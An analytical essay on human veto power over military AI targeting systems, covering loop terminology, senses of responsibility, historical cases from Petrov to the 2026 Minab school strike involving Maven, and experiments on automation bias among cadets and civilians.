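# Human vetoes over military AI: who is responsible when a person could have overridden the system

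## What is a human veto over a military AI system?

A human veto over a military AI system is a person's power to stop an action that the system has recommended or started. The person can refuse to approve a strike that the system proposes, or abort one that it has begun. The veto holder is whoever has that power over a given recommendation, and may be an analyst, a military lawyer or a general.

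Such arrangements are older than the present interest in AI, since armed forces have used computers for decades to help detect possible targets in the sky. Newer software learns from large amounts of data to pick out people, vehicles and buildings, and armies have reportedly used it in Gaza and Ukraine. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, reviewed the public reports on this software and described the assumption behind it that people remain the final decision-makers because they select, authorise or veto the targets. They doubted that this is always true in practice, and much of the dispute over military AI is about whether it is.

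### From data to strike

A decision support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person, but does not itself fire. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) list three functions of such software. It can describe a situation by filtering intelligence and flagging what seems relevant, predict events such as where enemy troops will move, and recommend a course of action, including nominating a target. One product may do all of this or only part.

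Older systems follow fixed rules. A program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed gives the same answer every time, and anyone can check the formula. Machine learning systems derive their own rules from examples, so a reviewer often cannot trace why one flagged a given building. Nadibaidze and colleagues use the word "support" because the field does, but they do not assume that the software helps the person who receives its output.

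Military doctrines divide targeting differently, but the steps are roughly collecting data, nominating targets, ranking them, passing them to a person, striking, and assessing the result. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives a hypothetical example that covers most of this sequence. The system gathers intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles, and civilians' social media posts about unusual military traffic. It uses this data to nominate and rank targets, and lists each one with a confidence level, its sources, and an estimate of the harm to nearby civilians.

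The list then goes to people. A targeting analyst chooses a target and asks for strike options, and the system pairs the available aircraft or other platforms with munitions. New intelligence then indicates that the target is about to move. The analyst asks for new options that use only what is already in the area, and the only munition available there has a larger blast radius. An officer, the authorising commander and a military lawyer must weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to bystanders. If they approve, the strike goes ahead, and software may then help to assess the damage.

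More than one person holds a veto. The analyst can pass over an entry, the lawyer can object, and the commander can refuse, but each acts after the system has done much of the work. Blanchard and Bruun note that the stages of targeting overlap and loop back, and that a decision to use force may originate well before the attack. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform about 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. By the time a recommendation reaches a veto holder, other people and other software have largely determined which buildings anyone looked at.

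*Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) distinguishes between using decision support to process intelligence and using it to nominate targets. One reason to keep these uses apart is that a mistake in the intelligence is harder for a reviewer to catch. The reviewer sees a nomination as a proposal, but the intelligence behind it looks like fact.

### How an autonomous weapon differs

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Its sensors measure heat, shape, movement or a radar signal, and it fires when the readings fit a general "target profile", such as the signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activates the weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or when or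 where. The definition does not require AI, and it covers landmines and some of the defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles.

Decision support does not involve a veto in this sense, because a person must act on its output before an error can cause harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it will attack unless something prevents it. Blanchard and Bruun contrast this with a decision support system, where the same mistake leads to harm only if a person accepts the false information and acts on it. People using an autonomous weapon decide earlier and in general terms, by choosing the kinds of object it may attack, while a person using decision support still decides about this particular building or man. Policy has tended to treat decision support as safer, and Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, did not cover it when Rosen and Anderson-Samways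 wrote.

The two categories are less separate in practice than in theory. The American Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which the system detects and selects a target and the operator decides whether to engage it, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun use this example to argue that configuration and orders can determine which category the same hardware falls into.

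Someone usually holds a veto over autonomous weapons too. According to the ICRC, an operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene, and users of several defensive systems can cancel or suspend an attack. The two technologies differ in when the person has to act.

### In the loop and on the loop

The usual terms for the human's role come from control engineering, where "the loop" is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, gives widely quoted definitions. With a human in the loop, a robotic weapon delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it delivers force while an operator oversees it and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it needs no human input. The first two terms also apply when the system that makes a recommendation is separate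 from the weapon. A person is in the loop if nothing happens without their active approval, and on the loop if the action proceeds unless they stop it.

| | In the loop | On the loop |
|---|---|---|
| How the person vetoes | Refuses approval | Aborts the action |
| If the person does nothing | No strike | The strike goes ahead |
| How a wrongful strike gets through | The person approves it | The person fails to stop it |

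Both columns describe a veto, but with opposite defaults, and the default determines who bears the consequences of distraction, hesitation or a broken radio link. A reviewer's indecision blocks the strike if she is in the loop and lets it through if she is on the loop.

The main argument for moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" is speed. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who told a US Senate committee in 2020 that the armed forces had to make this move. He said machines could then do what they should do "at the speed of relevance", while people kept the key ethical decisions. The change saves time because the system no longer waits for a person to authorise each action, but that person now has to notice which actions to stop.

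DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Department of Defense to give up this vocabulary. One of his objections is that whether a person is in, on or out of the loop depends on which process is being described. Adaptive cruise control, for example, keeps a car at a distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if it is managing speed and distance, which the driver only monitors. *Principles into Practice* gives a military example, the AMRAAM air-to-air missile. A human is in the loop when the pilot decides to launch, but out of it once the missile is guiding itself to the target with its own radar.

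The complaint is sound, though for a veto it can be remedied fairly simply by naming the action that the person can stop. The pilot has a veto over the launch but may not have one over the last few seconds of flight. Another of DiNapoli's objections has no such remedy. The loop vocabulary sets no minimum quality of involvement, so it applies equally to a commander who studies a strike for a day and a clerk who presses a key every few seconds.

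Even some supporters of autonomous weapons have worried that an operator might simply approve whatever the system proposes. Human Rights Watch quotes one of them, the US Army lawyer Jeffrey Thurnher, who held that human oversight would be ineffective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous when a human is nominally on the loop but the supervision is very limited. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, adds to the concern.

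Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, extends the criticism to decision-support systems. The law of war requires people to judge whether a target is lawful in its circumstances. She argues that a system that generates target profiles removes that context, so the reviewer can authorise the finished profile but cannot really assess it. She exempts tools that only display information and leave people to work out who or what may be a target.

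Villar's argument goes too far as a claim about every system that nominates targets. The ranked list in Rosen and Anderson-Samways's example comes with its sources, and a reviewer with an hour and access to the original images could recover a good deal of the context, though she would recover much less in a minute and a half. The argument is most convincing when reviewers have little time and many recommendations to check, which is also when armed forces have the most reason to want the software.

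### The reviewing officer

An invented case combines these conditions. A decision support system sends a reviewing officer at a headquarters forty recommended strikes an hour. That gives her ninety seconds for each, and any extra time she spends on one comes out of another. She may reject any of them. One afternoon the system recommends a strike on a building that an outdated record lists as an enemy command post. The building is now a clinic. She approves the strike, and civilians die.

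The officer's case is realistic. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list outdated data among the faults that can pass directly into decisions to use force, even when a person remains formally in control. Buildings used as temporary command posts are also difficult targets, because their status depends on what people are doing in and around them. The ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025) describes a related case, in which a system for finding temporary command centres mistakes peaceful gatherings for enemy activity because its training data did not sufficiently reflect local religious or cultural practices. The officer might see the same thing on her screen whether the fault lay in what the system had learned or, as in her case, in a file that nobody had corrected.

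The example deliberately leaves out whether the screen showed the date of the record, whether anything in the imagery looked like a clinic, how often the system had been right that week, and what her superiors would have done if she had rejected ten strikes in a row. A reader's verdict will probably depend on these facts.

Suppose the default is reversed, so that the system launches the strike when the ninety seconds run out unless she aborts. She looks at the building and hesitates too long, and the same civilians die, this time without her pressing anything.

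### Five senses of "responsible"

People who argue about a case like this may agree that the officer is responsible and mean quite different things by it.

Causal responsibility concerns how much a person's contribution determined the outcome. If the operator had rejected the recommendation, or if a clerk had updated the record, the clinic would still be standing. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a post. The operator's job is to check each recommendation, even on days when all of them are correct. Moral responsibility means that it is appropriate to blame or praise a person for an act, an omission or an outcome. If the operator had noticed ambulances at the door and approved the strike anyway because her shift was ending, almost anyone would blame her.

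The remaining two depend on institutions. Legal liability means being subject to punishment, or to a duty to compensate, under some body of law. A military court might acquit her while her state still owed money to the families. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences. For example, an inquiry might question her about those ninety seconds and have the power to remove her from the post.

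Arguments for human vetoes often shift from one of these to another. DiNapoli quotes IBM's claim that keeping a human in the loop helps to ensure that "an actual person is accountable" for what an AI system does. That may be true in the sense that there will be somebody to question. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to go further and designate a specific individual as accountable for every engagement that involves AI-generated targets. An order can do that immediately, but it can't settle whether the individual deserves blame, since that depends on what she knew, what she could have found out and what she could do about it.

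The officer's moral standing as a veto holder concerns whether she deserves blame, praise or excuse, and who is entitled to blame her. Philosophers often use "moral standing" for a different question, whether a being's interests count at all, which is not in doubt for the officer. Excusing her means accepting that the strike was wrong but holding that she is not at fault for it, perhaps because she had no way of knowing. Praise depends on why she used the veto. An officer who stops the strike because the date of the record bothered her has earned some credit, and more than an officer who rejects every tenth recommendation at random and happens to save the clinic.

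Who may blame her is a separate question, because even an accurate reproach can come from someone who isn't entitled to make it. The families of the dead seem entitled to blame her. The commander who set the pace at forty an hour is in a weaker position to do so, even if he is right that she was careless, because he helped make carelessness likely. Unlike the clerk, the programmer and the people in the clinic, she could have rejected the strike. Does that power make her responsible for the outcome?

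## What has happened when people could override military systems?

Real cases supply some of the facts that the invented one leaves out. The most important are what the system indicated, what the person could know, how long they had to decide, and what happened to them afterwards. The earlier cases predate machine learning in weapons, but the people involved faced much the same choice between a machine's output and their own judgement.

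### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. They then reported four more launches, and the system rated the warning's reliability at the highest level. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel in charge of the shift at a bunker south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real, and he told them it was false.

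Petrov had little evidence by which to judge the alarm. Ground-based radar showed nothing, but missiles from America would not yet have come within its range. David Hoffman, who interviewed him for the *Washington Post* article *I Had a Funny Feeling in My Gut* (1999), reported that Petrov decided about five minutes after the alarm began. Petrov reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he doubted the satellite network, which had only recently entered service. He told the BBC in 2013 that he had put the odds of the alarm being real at about even. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

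Petrov's superiors praised him at first, then reprimanded him for failing to keep up the log during the alarm. He got no reward, which he said was because honouring him would have meant blaming the people who had built the system. He left the army soon afterwards. Much of the story comes from what he said years later.

Petrov could veto a warning at an early stage, much like an analyst who can pass over an entry on a target list. He could not launch anything, and if he had reported the attack as real, his superiors would still have had to decide what to do. He is often described as the man who prevented a nuclear war, but this overstates his power. He used his veto well because his idea of what an attack should look like gave him a reason for doubt that did not come from the satellites. That reason was not very strong, since a small first strike was possible.

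### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them, although the airliner was climbing.

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and displays the tracks to the crew. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of West Point cadets, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output under extreme stress. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty in 1988, supports a narrower claim. The ship's data tapes showed an aircraft climbing steadily within a civilian air corridor and transmitting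 a civilian identification code. Those readings were consistent with an airliner, but military aircraft could transmit the same type of code, and Aegis left the crew to decide how to identify the aircraft. The crew therefore went against the data Aegis displayed, rather than overruling an identification it had made.

The crew could have found out that the aircraft was climbing by reading its altitude several times from a small screen, but the large displays did not show the trend, and one crew member kept announcing that it was descending. Another had briefly picked up a military code and attached it to the airliner, though the code probably came from a different aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force shared with civilian airlines. According to the investigation, the captain had about three minutes and forty seconds between first hearing of a possible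 threat and deciding to fire.

Fogarty thought stress and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major role. The Navy punished nobody, and the captain later received a medal for his time in command. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) treats the shootdown as a case of bias against the automation. That fits the crew's discounting of the altitude readings, but they believed the stray military code, which also came from the ship's equipment. They accepted the output that matched the attack they expected and discounted the rest. The case also isn't strictly a veto, because the captain gave the order himself and Aegis had not recommended a strike that anyone could refuse.

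### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft twice during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot's crew fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in 2004. The Tornado had not answered the battery's electronic identification request, probably because its transponder had failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They lacked a working link to their battalion headquarters, which might have had a fuller picture of the airspace. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. The board believed that the system would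 probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft was about to change its flight path. The findings listed broad classification criteria, training and airspace control among the contributing factors, and recorded no punishment of the crew.

Ten days later a Patriot battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to *Army of None* (2018) by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, an officer ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution. The system was in its automatic firing mode, so it fired once they were ready. If this account is right, nobody approved the engagement, and the people who could have prevented it did not realise that their order would let the system fire without further approval.

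The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were in the loop and approved a false recommendation, whereas the crew that shot down the F/A-18 were on the loop, at least for those few seconds, without knowing it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita cite Patriot as an example of people following incorrect directions from automation. The crews' trust in the system partly reflected how the Army had designed it to be operated. A 2005 review of Patriot's performance by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described a largely automatic way of operating designed for heavy missile attacks. In such an attack, a crew that stops to check may be dead before it finishes. In 2003, however, Iraq fired few missiles and coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties, so most of what passed in front of the radars was friendly.

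### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's war in Gaza after October 2023 brought the first widely reported large-scale use of AI recommendations. The Israeli military's Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures to attack, while its Lavender system assesses people. Six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender to Yuval Abraham (2024) for *Lavender*, an investigation in the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine. They said the system scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants.

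According to Abraham, officers often spent about twenty seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Nobody required them to examine the intelligence behind the score. One officer said he had "zero added-value as a human". The military had allegedly checked a sample of several hundred names before adopting the system widely, and found it was right about 90 per cent of the time. If the same rate had held across all 37,000, some 3,700 people on the list would have had only a loose connection to an armed group, or none. Checking a target's sex would have caught very few of these errors, since most of the people wrongly listed were presumably men.

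The Israeli military denied this account. It said it used no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the requirements of international law.

A footnote to the West Point study gives a third version. Kahn and colleagues call the early reports of decisions made in a few seconds "likely incorrect", citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* article by Elizabeth Dwoskin. They say the use of Lavender instead reflected the level of confidence that human commanders were willing to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

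Even with that correction, Abraham's account of officers approving targets in twenty seconds could be true. The footnote gives no other figure for how long reviews took, and a low confidence threshold set by commanders would make quick approvals more likely, because an officer whose orders treat a certain score as sufficient has little left to check. But the correction changes who would be at fault. If the officers were applying a threshold their commanders had chosen, the problem was not automation bias, and training the officers to be more sceptical would not have fixed it.

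The evidence doesn't show which version is right. Abraham's sources were anonymous and described their own units, and the military has an obvious interest in its denial. Abraham's report describes no disciplinary action against any officer who approved the strikes.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and targeting in one interface. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how it works. Computer-vision models find possible targets in satellite or drone footage and draw yellow boxes around them. The user can select a possible target and compare nearby aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. An algorithm can rank these options,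 and the user can order the attack without leaving the platform.

Maven also reduces the number of people involved in targeting. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which an American corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000. This is a large gain in efficiency, but it also means that far fewer people see each target. Those no longer involved include people who had no formal veto but might have noticed something wrong.

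American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The total had passed 13,000 by 9 April, according to Vision of Humanity, which cites US Central Command (CENTCOM), the command that runs American operations in the region. A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds, close to the pace in the case of the reviewing officer. But many people worked in parallel, and planners had prepared targets before the war began, so this average doesn't show how long anyone had to review a target.

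*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times and based on interviews with unnamed officials, provides more direct evidence. People involved in an internal Pentagon inquiry said that staff had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets in earlier conflicts, and that Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes. They gave no figure for how long a lawyer or commander then spent on each entry.

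Claude, Anthropic's large language model, was part of Maven during the war, but accounts of what it did differ. The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) relays a *Washington Post* report that called the technology the most advanced AI the US military had ever used in warfare. According to The Decoder, the *Post* also reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude is an add-on that helps coordinate Maven's other components and makes them easier to use, and that it does not directly recommend targets itself.

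These reports are compatible if "the system" in the *Post*'s account means Maven as a whole. Iran has made a stronger claim. Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026) reported that Iran's representative told the UN Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the United States had used Maven and Claude to identify and prioritise targets on the first day. He cited published reports, so his statement is not independent evidence of what Claude did.

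Defense One notes that Pentagon policy still required people to select all targets. Formally, then, every strike had somebody in the loop.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. After an investigation, Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian officials also reported more than 150 dead, but said around 120 were schoolchildren. In March, Defense One put the death toll at 175.

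The Pentagon has not published its findings. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that by early March an initial military inquiry had found American forces likely responsible. Most of what the public knows about the fuller investigation comes from the officials who spoke to Bloomberg.

Those officials said that American records had for years listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Staff entered it into Maven along with other potential targets, and it "ultimately emerged" as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Reports up to April had pointed to outdated intelligence but had not established that Maven nominated the school. The officials' account goes further, but it leaves open whether software picked the site or people did so while using the software.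 Either way, the record was wrong before Maven processed it, as with the clinic.

People could have known that the building was a school. Commercial satellite images show that walls and entrances separating it from the military base were in place by about 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch. The school operated openly. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a *New York Times* finding that targeting officials used imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, since an image from 2019 should have shown the new walls. Perhaps the military's image was older than reported, or nobody recognised what it showed.

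It is much less clear what a reviewer at CENTCOM could have seen on the day. No public account identifies the people who approved this target or describes what appeared on their screens or how long they spent. According to the Los Angeles Times, the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise targets. Some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials did not know why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, so some staff had apparently been relying on a check that Maven did not yet perform.

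The Pentagon had also removed one of the human checks. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the teams working to reduce civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, and CENTCOM's own team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is uncertain whether one would have caught the mistake.

Speed only partly explains what happened. Defense One concluded in March that the speed of targeting had overwhelmed the military's ability to verify its data, but the record had been wrong for years before the war, when nobody was in a hurry, and the 2019 observation never reached the database that targeting staff used. The rush in February mattered because it reduced the chance that someone would catch an old mistake at the last stage.

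A UN fact-finding mission reached a harsher judgement in September. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports its conclusion that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. The mission concluded that the United States acted recklessly because it knew of a substantial risk that it was hitting a civilian object. Its standard was "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than the standard in a criminal trial. The mission also said that American forces had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. Bloomberg's sources instead describe a building that stayed on a list because of its old classification. Both accounts could be true, but a tip about a commander would have given reviewers another reason to approve the strike and another claim to verify.

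The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that investigators interviewed service members involved in the attack. No published account mentions any disciplinary action. Officials who described the inquiry said it had been nearly complete for months, but The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way.

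### Trust and distrust

People have made fatal errors both by believing a false classification, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did, and by disregarding accurate readings, as the crew of the Vincennes did. Telling operators to be more sceptical of the system might have saved the Tornado, but it would have been poor advice on the Vincennes, where the small screen showed the correct altitude. Petrov had more time than the Patriot crew and slightly more than the captain of the Vincennes. He also had a reason for doubt that did not depend on the system he was judging. At Minab, the 2019 observation provided a similar reason, but it was in a database that the targeting staff did not use.

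These cases cannot show how often people get such decisions wrong, because they became known for outcomes that were terrible or nearly so. An officer who correctly rejects or approves a target rarely makes the news. Experiments are better suited to measuring how often people err, because the researchers know which advice was wrong.

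## How often do people override AI advice that is wrong?

People's readiness to reject wrong AI advice varies greatly with the task, so there is no general rate. In one experiment, West Point cadets switched to an AI's wrong answer in roughly one case in twelve. In another, civilians on a simulated drone mission usually reversed their judgement about a target when a robot's advice contradicted it, although the advice was random. Israeli military personnel who reviewed proposed strikes relied on a targeting system less than on human analysts.

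The override rate is the share of a system's recommendations that people reject. To judge from it whether they are using a veto well, we also need to know which recommendations were wrong. Reviewers who reject 5 per cent may be catching every mistake, or they may be rejecting good advice and approving bad advice.

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Correct use | Possible algorithm aversion |
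| The advice is wrong | Possible automation bias | Correct rejection |

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject sound advice from an automated system in favour of one's own judgement. The word "possible" appears in the table because a single wrong answer doesn't prove a bias. Someone who follows a source that is nearly always right will occasionally make a mistake by following it, even if they rely on it no more than its accuracy warrants.

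### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong guidance, as the reviewing officer does when she approves the strike on the clinic. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. "Omission" here refers to the missing alert, not to whether the person pressed a button.

Errors of omission can occur with software that labels objects on a screen. According to an article from the Australian Army Research Centre, such software can classify only the kinds of objects in its digital library. An operator who has come to rely on the labels may miss anything unlabeled. The staff who expected Maven to flag stale intelligence before the Minab strike may have made a similar mistake. A veto offers little protection against this kind of error because no warning prompts the person to use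 it.

The best-known early evidence comes from aviation. In *Electronic Checklists* (1992), Mosier, Palmer and Degani put airline crews in a flight simulator and gave them conflicting signs of engine trouble. Some crews had a paper checklist, while others had an automated one that recommended shutting down the wrong engine. Of the crews with the automated checklist, 75 per cent shut down that engine, compared with 25 per cent of those with paper. The study was small and is more than thirty years old, but it had a comparison group, which accounts of real accidents lack. A quarter of the paper crews made the same mistake, so automation probably does not explain every wrong shutdown in the other group.

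### Why rare errors are harder to catch

A more accurate system can make people worse at noticing its mistakes. Lyell and Coiera reported in a 2016 review, cited by Kahn and colleagues, that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

How often a reviewer overrides wrong advice depends partly on how often she has seen the system make mistakes. If an officer reviews forty recommendations an hour and the system is right 90 per cent of the time, it makes about four mistakes an hour, which is often enough to keep her looking. If it is right 99.9 per cent of the time, it makes about one mistake in 25 hours of work. Nearly every check she makes in between will confirm the recommendation, and each one takes time.

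The other part is statistical, and it would affect even a reviewer who never got tired or bored. Suppose that her quick check raises a doubt about 90 per cent of wrong recommendations, but also about 10 per cent of right ones. Over 1,000 recommendations from a system that is right 90 per cent of the time, she will doubt 90 of the 100 wrong ones and 90 of the 900 right ones, so half of her doubts are justified. If the system is right 99 per cent of the time, she will doubt 9 of the 10 wrong ones and 99 of the 990 right ones, so only 9 of her 108 doubts, or about 8 per cent, are justified. Her check is as accurate as before, but most of her doubts are now mistaken. If she learns to ignore them, she will usually be right to do so, but she will also approve every wrong strike the system recommends.

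Whether the officer should ignore her doubts depends on how much harm each choice could do. If pausing to investigate means at worst that a minor target escapes, and a wrong approval kills the patients in a clinic, then it is worth carrying out twelve investigations to find one real error. An officer who disregards a doubt because it is probably mistaken can therefore be relying on the system too much, even though her estimate of its accuracy is correct.

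More accurate software may also save fewer lives than its accuracy suggests if its reviewers relax. When a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations and reviewers stop 90 of them, 10 get through. If a better system makes 10 errors in 1,000 but its reviewers stop only one, 9 still get through.

### Identifying aircraft

The largest experiment on a military task is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to identify an aircraft as their own military's or an adversary's from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wingtips and tail. They first practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then completed ten test rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and part of the aircraft obscured.

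After each answer, most participants received advice attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep their first answer or switch.

Participants switched their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. Advice that is randomly right half the time will contradict a person's first answer in about half of the rounds, however skilled the person is. If few people switched away from advice that agreed with them, participants therefore gave way in nearly half of all disagreements.

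The study mainly measures how often people switched their answers, but switching to follow advice isn't necessarily a mistake. The average participant identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, about what guessing would produce. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart loses nothing by taking advice, and has some reason to take it from a source that has been tested extensively. People who identified every practice aircraft correctly switched in about 18 per cent of rounds with AI advice, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

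Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. They combined participants' knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index, and found that reliance rose and then fell as the index increased. The predicted chance of switching answers in response to AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent at its peak for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

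The pattern is plausible, but the people in the middle weren't necessarily relying on AI too much just because they were readier to switch. An analysis in the appendix is more informative because it separates switches that corrected an error from switches that introduced one. Among participants who had done poorly during practice, accuracy in using the algorithm's advice rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

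Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, in which enough of the aircraft was visible for participants to check the advice against a guide.

The study reports two measures of how often people followed wrong AI advice. In a direct comparison of trials with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. These percentages seem to include rounds in which the advice was right, because the comparison covers 516 cadet trials, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets would have received AI advice of any kind, right or wrong. The second measure comes from a statistical model of only the rounds in which the advice was wrong, adjusted for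 age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and background in AI. The predicted probability of following the advice in those rounds was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. On both measures, cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as civilians.

The same comparison is doubtful evidence of a great deal of algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues counted a rejection of correct advice in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the civilians', and concluded that both groups were much more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. But if the advice was right in about half of the 516 cadet trials, the 229 rejections would mean that cadets refused correct advice nearly nine times in ten. More probably, the count includes cadets who had already given the correct answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't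 distinguish distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer with their measure.

The 8.3 per cent figure also leaves out some of the wrong recommendations that would get past a cadet. It counts only cadets who switched to the AI's wrong answer, not those who had already made the same mistake unaided. If one of those cadets held a veto over a strike, the strike would still go ahead. Cadets correctly identified about 77 per cent of the practice aircraft, and civilians about 52 per cent. If they did as well in the test rounds, roughly 30 per cent of wrong advice would have got past the cadets and about two-thirds would have got past the civilians. This estimate is rough, and time pressure could make the true figures worse. It suggests that much of the danger comes from reviewers who can't tell that the advice is wrong, and making them more sceptical would not help much with that.

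Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military education deserves some of the credit, but concede that they cannot prove this. The groups also differed in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT had made AI advice familiar to most people. The cadets were American, mostly male, and volunteers from a course that offered a little extra credit. They also began with more doubts about AI. On balance, they disagreed that it was more accurate than people, while the civilians agreed. Comparing the cadets with American university students tested in the same year would be a fairer test of the effect of a West Point education.

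Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and it made no significant difference whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm. The matched civilians barely reacted to either description. The cadets' response to information about quality was sensible, but in this experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. An officer who responded the same way could be misled by any system whose reputation was better than its performance on the day.

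### Advice about killing

Misidentifying an aircraft in a survey has no stated consequence, but participants in two other projects were asked to decide whether somebody should die. The results of those two projects were almost opposite.

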